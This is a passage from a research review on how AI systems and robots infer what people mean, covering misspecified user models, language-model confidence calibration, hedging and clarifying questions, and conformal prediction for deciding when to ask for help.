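*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much more an observer can infer about someone who is still learning to act well if it makes a stronger assumption about them. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss compared with the best behaviour shrinks towards zero, it can identify the learner's preferred action in each situation but can't infer anything general about how they rank the others. If it assumes that the learner follows the Boltzmann model, it can put a limit on the error in the whole inferred reward function, based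 on how often the learner visits each situation. However, a perfectly Boltzmann learner would need to know the exact value of every action, which real people don't. The assumption that makes the goal identifiable may therefore be false, and a reported confidence of 95% is conditional on the user model being right.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

A system can still check whether its model fits what it observes. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this by reinterpreting β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. Someone who walks around a coffee spill, for example, looks irrational to the robot only because its model leaves out the spill. The robot assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities as the person moves, giving less weight to older observations.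 When lower values become more likely, the robot's predictions spread out and it leaves the person more room.

To test this, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same space. They compared the adaptive robot with one that fixed β at 0.05 and one that fixed it at 10. All three performed similarly when people walked straight to a known goal. When people avoided an unknown spill, the adaptive robot generally kept further away from them and arrived sooner. When people walked to two known goals and then an unknown one, all three robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. The walks were recordings, so people couldn't react to the robot, and the study doesn't show how it would perform if they did.

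Adjusting β improves predictions of how someone will move, but it may not correct the belief about their goal. In the example with the missing goal C, β = 0.41 matches the observed 60/40 split between steps towards A and B, yet a system using this value would still give A a 98% probability after 50 steps. The low β is the warning sign, and a system that reports only its probabilities over goals would leave it out.

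*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this warning sign to decide how much a robot arm should learn from a person. When someone pushes the arm, the robot compares the push with the smallest one that would have changed the features it knows about, such as the height of the cup it is carrying, by the same amount. Pushing straight down lowers the cup efficiently. Someone trying to hold the cup upright may also change its height as a side effect, but with a larger push than that change needed. The robot then infers a low β and hardly changes its estimate of what the person wants.

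Twelve participants tried this method and a standard one, which learned fully from every correction, on four tasks. In two of the tasks, the robot's model lacked the feature that participants had to correct. The new method brought the robot's movements significantly closer to the intended ones on those two tasks (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference on the other two. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't feel that the robot understood them any better. That seems fair, because the method prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson without teaching it the right one. The researchers showed participants the movement to aim for, so the study had a reliable standard to score against but didn't test how well the method handles people's own preferences.

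Bobu and colleagues suggest that when β is low for every goal, the robot could stop and ask for clarification or, in other settings, ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring the correction seems much riskier, since a correction that the robot can't explain may be about something important that its designer left out.

Either response depends on noticing the problem in time. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated how quickly a robot could notice it. They treated the robot's belief as part of a physical system driven by the person's movements, then searched for the movements that would bring it to a target belief fastest. In their example, the robot expects a person in a bookshop to walk to the door. It considers only β = 1, meaning its model of the person works, and β = 0, meaning the model explains nothing. The target belief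 is 90% confidence that β = 0.

If the robot initially considers the two values equally likely, the shortest possible detection time ranges from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person starts. Detection is quick near the door, where the person can clearly walk away from it. It takes longer in a cramped corner, because the few available moves could all be part of a route to the door. Detection would also take longer if the person's movements were less revealing.

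Bajcsy and colleagues also found that detection takes longer if the robot starts with more trust in its model. For example, suppose each observation is three times as likely under β = 0 as under β = 1. A robot that starts out 50% confident that its model is wrong needs two observations to become 90% confident. It needs four if it starts at 10%, and seven if it starts at 1%. At their interval of about 0.45 seconds between observations, the delays are about 0.9, 1.8 and 3.2 seconds.

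### When the list can explain anything

All of these methods detect a wrong model by finding behaviour that no listed goal explains. A designer who lists many more goals to avoid having a wrong model also makes one harder to detect. As Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, a very flexible set of hypotheses may always contain one that fits what the person just did, and the robot will then mistake the effect of a missing goal for a little noise in the person's behaviour.

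This happened even though their list had only three features. They asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies, a goal that was not on the list. From one starting position, the robot correctly inferred that it could not explain the movements. From another, some people's paths happened to avoid a laptop, which was on the list, and the robot became confident that they wanted to protect the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because other people's paths had not avoided the laptop. Bobu and colleagues conclude that a robot with a flexible model needs plentiful and varied evidence to discover that it is wrong. They also note that their method can't tell a missing goal from a mistaken user model, since both lower β.

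The same objection applies to a language model that adds goals to its list during a conversation, as in Ma and colleagues' system. The model can easily write a goal that fits everything the user has said so far, so a better test is whether that goal predicts what the user does next.

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* recommends checks of this general kind, from outside the Bayesian calculation, because updating can only compare the hypotheses it is given. But such checks can be slow. In the example with the missing goal, the system is already 98% sure of A after 20 steps. If A were right, about 15 of those steps should have approached it, but only 12 did. A result that low would occur by chance about one time in seven, so it gives little reason for suspicion. After 100 steps, about 73 should have approached A and only 60 did, which would happen by chance less than one time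 in 200. Long before then, a system that acts once it is 85% sure would have acted as if the person wanted A.

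## How well do language models judge and report their uncertainty about what a user means?

Unlike the systems described so far, most assistants built on a language model don't keep an explicit probability for each goal. Their replies may give no sign that the request could be read another way. To find out how confident the model was, a researcher can look at the probabilities of the words it wrote, repeat the request to see whether the answer stays the same, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

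### Measuring a model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the file assistant has to reply with either "archive" or "delete", its probability for "archive" can serve as its confidence in that reading. Free text is harder to score because the probability of a single reading is split between different wordings, such as "archive them" and "move them to the archive". *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) limited this problem by having a model answer only 1 or 0. Many commercial models don't provide their token probabilities.

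If the token probabilities are too extreme, *temperature scaling* can flatten them. It applies the Boltzmann formula to the model's scores for the options, replacing β with 1/T, where T is a constant called the temperature. Researchers choose the T that best fits a set of cases with known answers. For example, T = 16.5 turns a 97/3 split between two options into 55/45.

Another approach is to have the model answer the same request several times, with some randomness in its output, and see whether the answers agree. But disagreement, like a low output probability, can come from uncertainty about what the request means or about the answer. A model asked how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has may give different numbers because the user might be counting nominations, or because the model hasn't reliably learned how many she won. A clarifying question would help only in the first case.

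Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, propose a method called INTENT-SIM that tries to isolate uncertainty about the user:

1. The model writes the clarifying question that it would ask about the request.
2. The model then plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model, which judges whether one sentence implies another, groups the answers that mean the same thing.
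4. The share of answers in each group becomes the probability $p_i$ of that reading.

INTENT-SIM then summarises these probabilities by their *entropy*:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero if every answer falls in the same group, and it is highest if the answers are spread evenly across the groups. In the Grammy example, the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations, and 80% of the simulated answers were "won", so the entropy is 0.50 nats (the unit when the formula uses natural logarithms). Another request was to translate "There, on the trunk." In that case, 60% of the simulated users meant part of a car and 40% meant a large box, so the entropy is 0.67 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two readings. The assistant therefore has more reason to ask about the trunk than about the Grammys.

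Zhang and Choi tested this with GPT-3 and two LLaMA-2 models on ambiguous factual questions, English-to-French translation, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. A good uncertainty score should pick out the requests where clarification would improve the model's answer. INTENT-SIM had the highest AUROC in four of the six combinations of task and model, but in one case its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance, and its best was only 0.628. In that best case, measuring disagreement among the model's answers did almost as well (0.625).

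These models are old, and newer ones may simulate users better. But even with better simulation, the clarifying question would still influence which readings end up on the list. If the file assistant asks "archive or delete?", its simulated users will tend to choose one of the two, even if many real users want the files compressed. For the factual questions, Zhang and Choi also had to infer the true reading from an annotator's answer, because the people who asked the questions weren't available to confirm it.

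The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. It can give a percentage, choose a label such as "somewhat high", or assign a probability to every option. A hybrid method called P(True) asks the model whether an answer is correct and uses the token probability of "true" as the confidence. Any model can state its confidence, but what it states may have little connection to how it chose its answer.

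### Choosing the piece a person describes

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared token probabilities with stated ones on a task where the model has to work out what a person means. The person sees a target pattern made of four puzzle pieces. The model sees 24 pieces, many of which look alike, but doesn't see the target. The person describes a piece and says where it goes, and the model picks one and places it. Using recorded sessions, Poelitz and colleagues labelled the piece the person meant in each instruction. The target limits what the person could have wanted, so these labels are probably much more reliable than an outsider's guess about an ordinary request.

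GPT-4.1 placed the right piece in 53% of 554 placements. The table compares three measures of its confidence in those placements.

| Measure of confidence | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.439 |
| Token probabilities after temperature scaling | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.271 |
| Stated probabilities | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.253 |

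The raw token probabilities were far too high. The stated probabilities were almost exactly right on average. They came from a separate request, in which the model saw the same conversation and assigned a probability to each of the 24 pieces without having to place one. Temperature scaling improved the token probabilities about as much, but it needs examples with known answers and access to token probabilities, which Poelitz and colleagues could not get for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

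Asking for stated probabilities improved calibration, but the differences in AUROC are not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that it made right and wrong placements easier to tell apart. Reporting the overall accuracy of 53% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.249, slightly better than that of the stated probabilities.

Poelitz and colleagues then replayed single moments from the recorded sessions to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at varying levels of difficulty. They first varied the instructions, from a version that gave the piece's number, colour and pattern to just "Place the next piece." From the most specific version to the vaguest, errors rose from 0% to 77% and the entropy of the stated probabilities rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats. This is equivalent to going from an even split among about 4 pieces to one among 16. The stated probabilities therefore reflected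 how vague the wording was, but they also showed considerable uncertainty about instructions the models always got right. When the instructions were vague, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 often didn't place a piece, while GPT-4.1 did this less.

Next, they kept the instruction the same and changed the other pieces. When "the spiral piece" could only mean one piece, the error rate was 19%. It rose to 50% when they added five similar spirals, but the entropy barely changed. Each step towards a more confusing set of pieces raised the entropy by 0.05 to 0.19 nats, about a fifth of the effect of vaguer wording, and the models were generally no more likely to hold back.

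The models usually kept most of their probability on a single piece, often the wrong one, whereas a calibrated model would have divided it among the spirals. When the models saw the pieces as images, adding the similar spirals changed the top-ranked piece in 38% of cases. Of those changes, 79% were to one of the look-alikes, compared with about 15% expected by chance. The probability of the top-ranked piece fell by only about 0.07.

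A model can detect vagueness from the instruction alone, but to detect look-alikes it must compare the instruction with everything the instruction might refer to. Similarly, a file assistant might detect that "clear out the old stuff" is vague but miss that the user has two project folders with nearly the same name. The result resembles the effect of a goal missing from the list, because the system becomes confident in a wrong candidate even though, in this case, the right one was on the list.

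The models rarely asked about their doubts. When shown images of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instruction turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. When they did ask, they nearly always named the piece that confused them. GPT-5 asked on 22% of the turns that the AI in the original session had got wrong and 11% of those it had got right, so its questions were at least partly aimed at the difficult cases. When GPT-5 received descriptions of the pieces instead of images, it asked more often, but its rates on those two groups of turns did not differ significantly.

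*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found a similar gap with ambiguous questions. Models often recognised that a question was ambiguous when asked to judge it, but when given only the question, they overwhelmingly answered it rather than asking for clarification. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask.

A designer could try to close this gap by having the system flag its uncertainty whenever its entropy is high. Poelitz and colleagues tested a rule that flags a placement if the entropy is above the median. Depending on the model and whether it was given images or text, the rule caught between 57% and 68% of the wrong placements, but it also flagged between 41% and 48% of the right ones.

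### What people do with the model's doubts

Poelitz and colleagues then gave 210 people recordings of these sessions, each ending with a message from GPT-4.1 about the piece it had placed. Participants took the role of the person giving instructions. They could see the target pattern and decided whether to accept the placement, undo it, ask the model to explain, or give a more specific instruction. The study had five versions, with about 42 people in each. The model had placed the right piece 36% of the time in these recordings, so people should have rejected most of the placements.

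| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | How confident the model sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 |
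| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 83 |

The original messages often just repeated the person's words. If someone asks for "the pink piece" and the model replies that it has placed the pink piece, the person doesn't learn which pink piece it chose. Participants who saw only these messages couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. Adding a precise description made the messages about five words longer and reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 21 percentage points, with almost no effect on acceptance of right ones.

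Adding hedges to the descriptions reduced acceptance of wrong placements by another 21 points (p = 0.049). But Poelitz and colleagues used the correct answers to put hedges on about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. A deployed assistant wouldn't have those answers, and if it knew which placements were wrong, it should choose different pieces instead of hedging. The 36% is therefore a target for well-placed hedges.

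The study tested hedges that a real system could use by adding the same wording whenever the entropy of the model's stated probabilities was above 1.34 nats. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong placements, but 64% of all placements were wrong, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. This was an especially hard test for this kind of hedge because the stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.50 on the recordings used, down from 0.65 on the full set.

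Misplaced hedges seem to have misled people. With hedges, people accepted 49% of the correct placements that the rule flagged, compared with 87% of the same kind of placements when no hedges were shown. They also accepted slightly more of the errors that the rule missed (62% compared with 56%), perhaps because they took the absence of a hedge as reassurance. The model's own hedges were clearly less useful than the well-placed ones. The evidence that they were worse than no hedges is weaker, because the overall difference from descriptions alone was not statistically significant.

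All these participants judged recordings, so the model never answered their questions or corrected a piece. In a live session, someone who doubted a correct placement might lose only a few seconds by checking it.

### Confidence about facts

The puzzle results concern what a person means, but most recent research on language models' confidence concerns facts, partly because factual questions have known answers to check against. That research shows how these models tend to report uncertainty, though its figures may not apply to uncertainty about what people mean.

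Models are generally too sure of their answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models how confident they were in their answers to six sets of questions, including trivia, logic and reading comprehension. The models were 88% confident on average but 79% accurate. They date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may differ.

Difficulty had a strong effect that the average doesn't show. Models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as psychologists have also found with people. To study this pattern, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which someone of a given sex would die, given that the person had already reached a certain age. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers could check against official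 life tables. For guesses within one year, stated confidence averaged 34%, but the true probability was 9.6%. These questions tested predictions about population statistics, not judgments about anyone's intentions.

Models designed to reason before answering were much better calibrated on this test, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for the other models, even though their guesses were only slightly better. If the pattern of overconfidence on hard cases and underconfidence on easy ones also holds for requests, an assistant will tend to be most overconfident about the users who are hardest to understand. The doubt that models reported about perfectly clear puzzle instructions fits the pattern of underconfidence on easy cases.

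Training a model to follow instructions appears to be one cause of overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after this training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Measured from token probabilities, the models' accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with the training, but their ECE also rose by 0.13. Putting the questions in the usual chat format raised ECE by almost another 0.03.

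The researchers then showed the trained models identical answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. On average, models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence with P(True), 18 when the models gave a percentage, and 27 when they chose a label. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore improves calibration without retraining.

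This suggests a reason for an assistant to estimate its confidence before it commits to a reading. If it first replies "I'll archive these" and then has to say how sure it is, its own reply may inflate the estimate. The stated probabilities in the puzzle study may have been better calibrated partly because they came from a request that didn't show the model its choice, but Poelitz and colleagues didn't test this.

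A model's stated confidence may also reflect whether it will commit to an answer more than whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, and only then told them they could either give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across four models and two sets of questions, stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The median difference in AUROC was 0.20 for confidence given as a number but only 0.02 for token probabilities after temperature scaling, which also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated numbers did.

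Part of this could occur even if the model's confidence is purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, its confidence will predict that decision very well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence shared with the token probabilities. What was left still predicted whether the model would answer, but had almost no relation to whether the answer was right. The difference between the two roles of stated confidence also appeared in four reasoning models.

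This result conflicts somewhat with the puzzle results, where stated and token probabilities had about the same AUROC. The studies used different tasks and different ways of asking for confidence, so it's hard to say which difference matters. But if Kumaran's result extends to requests, when an assistant says it is 90% sure you want archiving, that figure may mainly reflect how ready it is to archive.

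Training can improve stated confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model according to both its answer and its stated confidence $p$. A right answer earned $2p - p^2$ and a wrong one earned $-p^2$. If the answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$q(2p - p^2) + (1-q)(-p^2) = 2pq - p^2,$$

which is highest when $p = q$. A model that is right 70% of the time therefore expects 0.49 if it reports 70%, but only 0.40 if it claims certainty. After this training, the ECE on factual questions fell from 0.38 to 0.05, while accuracy stayed about the same.

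They also trained a model to write a marker whenever a step in its reasoning seemed unreliable. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. The marker could prompt an assistant to ask the user a question before it acts, whereas a score given at the end may come too late. But to train a model to give either signal when it handles requests, a designer would need to know what each user really wanted, and whether a user keeps a result is a poor guide to that.

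A single score also reveals little about how confidence changes during a conversation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked a small Llama model factual questions and then replied with messages meant to change its answers. Its ECE, based on token probabilities, rose by 10 to 20 percentage points on three sets of questions. In 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small additional network to estimate confidence from the model's internal state at each turn. This kept the ECE after the persuasive message below 7%.

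This result is about facts and shouldn't be applied directly to intentions. A user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia gives the model no good reason to agree, but when a user says "no, I meant delete them", the model has nearly the best evidence it could get of what they meant. A model trained to resist all pressure would be worse at understanding people, so a similar test for requests would have to distinguish corrections from persuasion.

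### Predicting what someone will like

Schwager and colleagues gave models between 3 and 71 of a real user's earlier reactions to comments on RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site, then asked whether the user had liked or disliked the next comment. They checked the answers against what the user had clicked. They tested two versions of Ministral 3, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 13,759 reactions from 783 users. The baseline was the proportion of earlier comments that the user had liked.

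| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| User's past proportion of likes | 59.0% | 0.064 |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 49.1% | 0.165 |
| 8-billion-parameter model | 53.6% | 0.200 |
| 3-billion-parameter model after training on this task | 70.9% | 0.009 |
| 8-billion-parameter model after training on this task | 75.8% | 0.006 |

Before training on the task, the larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but worse calibrated. It was 75% confident on average when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so its confidence barely helped identify its mistakes. Both models did worse than the simple baseline on both measures. Since about 61% of the reactions in the data were likes, a program that always predicted "like" would probably have been more accurate than either model.

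Training on 57,185 reactions from other users improved both accuracy and calibration. It also widened the gap in the larger model's confidence between when it was right (78%) and when it was wrong (66%). This is encouraging for products that collect a clear signal of what users want. But an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.006 across hundreds of people doesn't show that the model is calibrated for each of them.

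A click is also a much simpler target than the intention behind a request. The task was easier than reading a clear instruction because there were only two possible answers, but harder because the models didn't see the news article that the comment was about. Two sizes of one model are too few to show that larger models are generally worse calibrated about people, but they show that a designer can't assume calibration will improve with accuracy.

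### How to tell the user

Even if the file assistant has a reasonable estimate that there is a 70% chance the user means archiving, it still has to decide how to communicate its doubt. It could give the number, hedge, state its assumption, list the possible readings, or ask a question.

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about confidence scores on a chatbot's answers. Some took a score to be the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or how much of it came from the cited source. One person said that high confidence would mean the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. When a user makes a request, "70% confident" could also refer to the assistant's interpretation of the request or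 to its chance of completing the task.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, using answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. They compared percentages, labels and other signs of confidence with information about sources and with no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how people judged the chatbot, but only until people learned whether the answer was right. All of this concerns factual answers, but it suggests that simply showing a number is unlikely to change people's judgments of a chatbot much.

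Hedges have a different problem because people attach different numbers to the same word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Language models seem to interpret such words roughly as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared models with the combined results of 20 human studies and found that they put the words in a similar order to people and agreed with them about the extremes. But matching the average person doesn't help much when a user says "possible" to mean 20%.

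Models can learn to express uncertainty in numbers or in words. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a model trained to predict its confidence as a number did only slightly better on factual questions than models trained to use words. Designers can therefore choose the form their users understand better. The puzzle study suggests that where hedges appear matters more than how they are worded, since the same phrases helped when they marked errors but did little good when they were based on the model's own uncertainty.

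The closest evidence for stating an assumption comes from the precise descriptions in the puzzle study. An assistant that says "I've moved the 40 drafts from before March to the archive" shows the user which reading it chose. It can describe every action this way, so, unlike with a hedge, it doesn't need to know when it might be wrong. That is a major advantage if its confidence is poorly calibrated. But the user has to read the description and notice the mismatch, and people in the puzzle study still accepted 57% of the wrong placements. For deletion, the assistant would need to state its assumption before acting.

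None of these experiments tested a list of readings, such as "You may want these files archived, or you may want them deleted." A list would show the user alternatives they might not have realised the assistant was considering, but whether people would use it is an open question. It would also be only as reliable as the assistant's beliefs about what the user means. In the puzzle with look-alikes, for example, a list of the most probable readings would often have put a wrong piece first and given the others too little probability to suggest a problem.

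A clarifying question reveals the assistant's doubt and gets new evidence from the user. People don't necessarily ask only when wording is ambiguous. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) studied people building structures from instructions and found that they asked mainly about details of the task, such as which way round something should go. They also often acted first and then asked "like that?", which the language models in the study never did. Acting first and then asking is sensible when the action is easy to undo.

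Clarifying questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or didn't ask such questions. When it asked, people felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing results and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones with errors.

The errors violated constraints that the assistant had been explicitly told about. People who had answered questions were more likely to accept an error if it was in a part of the decision that the questions had covered. Being asked about something seems to have made them assume that the assistant had got it right. The file assistant could ask "archive or delete?", be told "archive", and put the files in the wrong archive, and the question might make its user less likely to notice. The assistant might counteract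 this by describing precisely what it did after getting the answer, but neither Zheng and colleagues nor Poelitz and colleagues tested questions and descriptions together.

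## Can a system guarantee how often it will misread people?

An assistant whose confidence estimates are unreliable can still control how often it misses what people want if it can keep several readings of a request open. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for deciding which readings to keep. These form a *prediction set*, which contains the right reading at a rate the designer chooses in advance, such as 90%. The method needs a sample of past requests whose intended meaning the designer knows.

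Suppose the file assistant's designer has 19 such requests. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each past request, take the probability that the assistant gave to the true reading and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the assistant gave the truth little chance.
2. Multiply the target by the number of past requests plus one, which gives 0.9 × 20 = 18, and take the 18th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
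3. For a new request, keep every reading that scores at most 0.85, which means every reading with a probability of at least 0.15.
4. Act if only one reading is left, and ask the user if there are more.

The assistant keeps both readings of the request to clear out the old files, which it judges 70% and 30% likely, so it asks the user which one is right. When the split is 90/10 for a request, it keeps only the more likely reading and acts on it.

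This works because of a simple fact about rankings. If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its true reading is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all 20 scores. In 18 of those places, it is no higher than the 18th smallest of the old scores, so the true reading stays in the set. If $C(X)$ is the set for request $X$, $Y$ is the true intention and α is the error rate that the designer accepts, the guarantee is

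$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee holds even if the assistant's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities make the sets larger. An assistant that often gave the true reading a probability of only 2% would end up with a threshold near 0.02 and keep almost every reading. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the extreme case the set contains every possible answer, which makes the guarantee true but useless.

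Nineteen requests is also a small sample. The 90% is an average over all the samples the designer might have collected, and a threshold set from 19 requests has about an 8% chance of covering fewer than 80% of future ones.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In its system, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its token probabilities for the five letters serve as its confidence in each option. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, conformal prediction may keep both options, and the robot then asks which bowl to use.

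Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 scenarios and made the threshold slightly stricter, so that the target would hold for 99% of the samples they could have drawn. They tested it in a simulation where a robot arm moved blocks and bowls, using instructions that were vague about the object, the number or the position. Overall, KnowNo came closer to its 85% target than any of the alternatives.

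They then tested physical robots on two tasks. In one, a robot sorted toy food to match a simulated person's preferences, using only partial information about them. In the other, a robot picked up objects in an office kitchen and put them away or threw them out.

| Task | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help | Right plan if it never asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials | 41% |
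| Kitchen, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials | 62% |

The robots chose the right plan about as often as guaranteed. The kitchen robot completed its tasks less often than that because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, and the guarantee doesn't cover failures in execution.

KnowNo had to ask a lot of questions to be this reliable, though fewer than the obvious alternative, which adds options in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. When that total was set to give the same rate of right plans, the kitchen robot using the alternative asked in 81% of trials. In a test without the physical robot, Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E. KnowNo still met its target, but asked 86% of the time.

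The guarantee of success also assumes that the person always answers correctly when the robot asks, and so did the experiments. Someone who hasn't decided what they want, or who picks an option without reading it, would lower the success rate even if every set contained the right option.

### Acting alone and asking too much

A robot could meet any target success rate by always asking about every option, so the rate is a poor measure of its judgement and of how often it is right when it acts alone.

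Suppose the file assistant considers only archiving and deletion, and every user wants one or the other. A set with both readings always includes the right one, so every miss happens when the assistant acts without asking. If it asks about half of all requests and only just meets its 90% target, it misreads 20% of the requests it acts on without asking, which is probably more than a user who hears "90% guaranteed" would expect.

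*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) measures both problems. The *overstep rate* is how often the planner was wrong when it was certain. The *over-ask rate* is how often it was uncertain when the task was unambiguous. The paper compares KnowNo with a method that first has a language model explain why the correct options in past tasks were correct. For each new task, the model is given the three most relevant explanations before it judges the options. The table shows results for GPT-4 Turbo on household tasks, some hazardous, with a target of 85% for the conformal methods.

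| Method | Right option in the set | Asked for help | Over-ask rate | Overstep rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning without it | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came within half a point of its target, but it overstepped in over a third of the cases where it was certain and asked for clarification on about half of the tasks that were already clear. The explanations reduced both problems. But the best results came from having the model list the valid options directly, without conformal prediction or any guarantee. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since conformal prediction tends to be more conservative. On this evidence, a designer would give up a lot of accuracy to get the guarantee, though the 96.5% is only an observed result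 and might not hold for other tasks.

An independent test was less encouraging. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on 1,000 newly written pairs of kitchen instructions, each with an ambiguous version and a clear one. With these methods, the robot typically either always asked for help or never did. In most cases, having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" gave more accurate results.

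Ivanova and colleagues repeated one of KnowNo's original experiments and got results consistent with the published ones, so the difference probably comes from their harder tasks. KnowNo's instructions had one step and involved three or four objects.

The models were GPT-4 and older or smaller ones, and current models may separate clear instructions from ambiguous ones better. Conformal prediction can't improve that separation because, like temperature scaling, it corrects for the overall level of confidence without changing the ranking of the options.

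### Longer tasks and conversations

In a task with several steps, a system can misread the person at any step, and each action affects what it faces next. Ren and colleagues therefore score a whole task by its worst step, the one where the model gave the right option the lowest probability, so that the target applies to complete tasks.

Guaranteeing coverage of whole tasks requires more questions as tasks get longer. If misses at different steps were independent, covering 90% of ten-step tasks would require covering about 99% of individual steps. The system would have to lower its threshold, which would leave more options in each set and lead it to ask more often. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes language models for planning with conformal prediction, still scores each mission by its worst step.

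Better probabilities can reduce the number of questions. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot predicts the outcomes of ten possible movements, and a model chooses among descriptions of them or "none of the above". Suppose the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten movements use the right-hand hole. A model that just picks the best description will be nearly certain of the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model list what the user might mean, estimate the probability of each meaning, and judge the movements separately under each one. Because the list then includes the possibility that the user is left-handed, the model gives some probability to "none of the above".

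The robot acts if the resulting set contains one movement, asks a question if it contains several options, and requests a physical demonstration if only "none of the above" is left. With 80 calibration examples and a target of 85%, this method gave the best balance between covering the right options and asking few questions. Having the model reason step by step before rating the options often made it ask almost every time. The tests used only 40 examples per task, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

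A system can also avoid questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) convert the set of possible intentions into a set of actions, and the robot asks only if that set contains more than one action. A robot sorting a carrot doesn't need to know whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce", and the file assistant doesn't need to ask whether a user wants archiving for safety or for tidiness.

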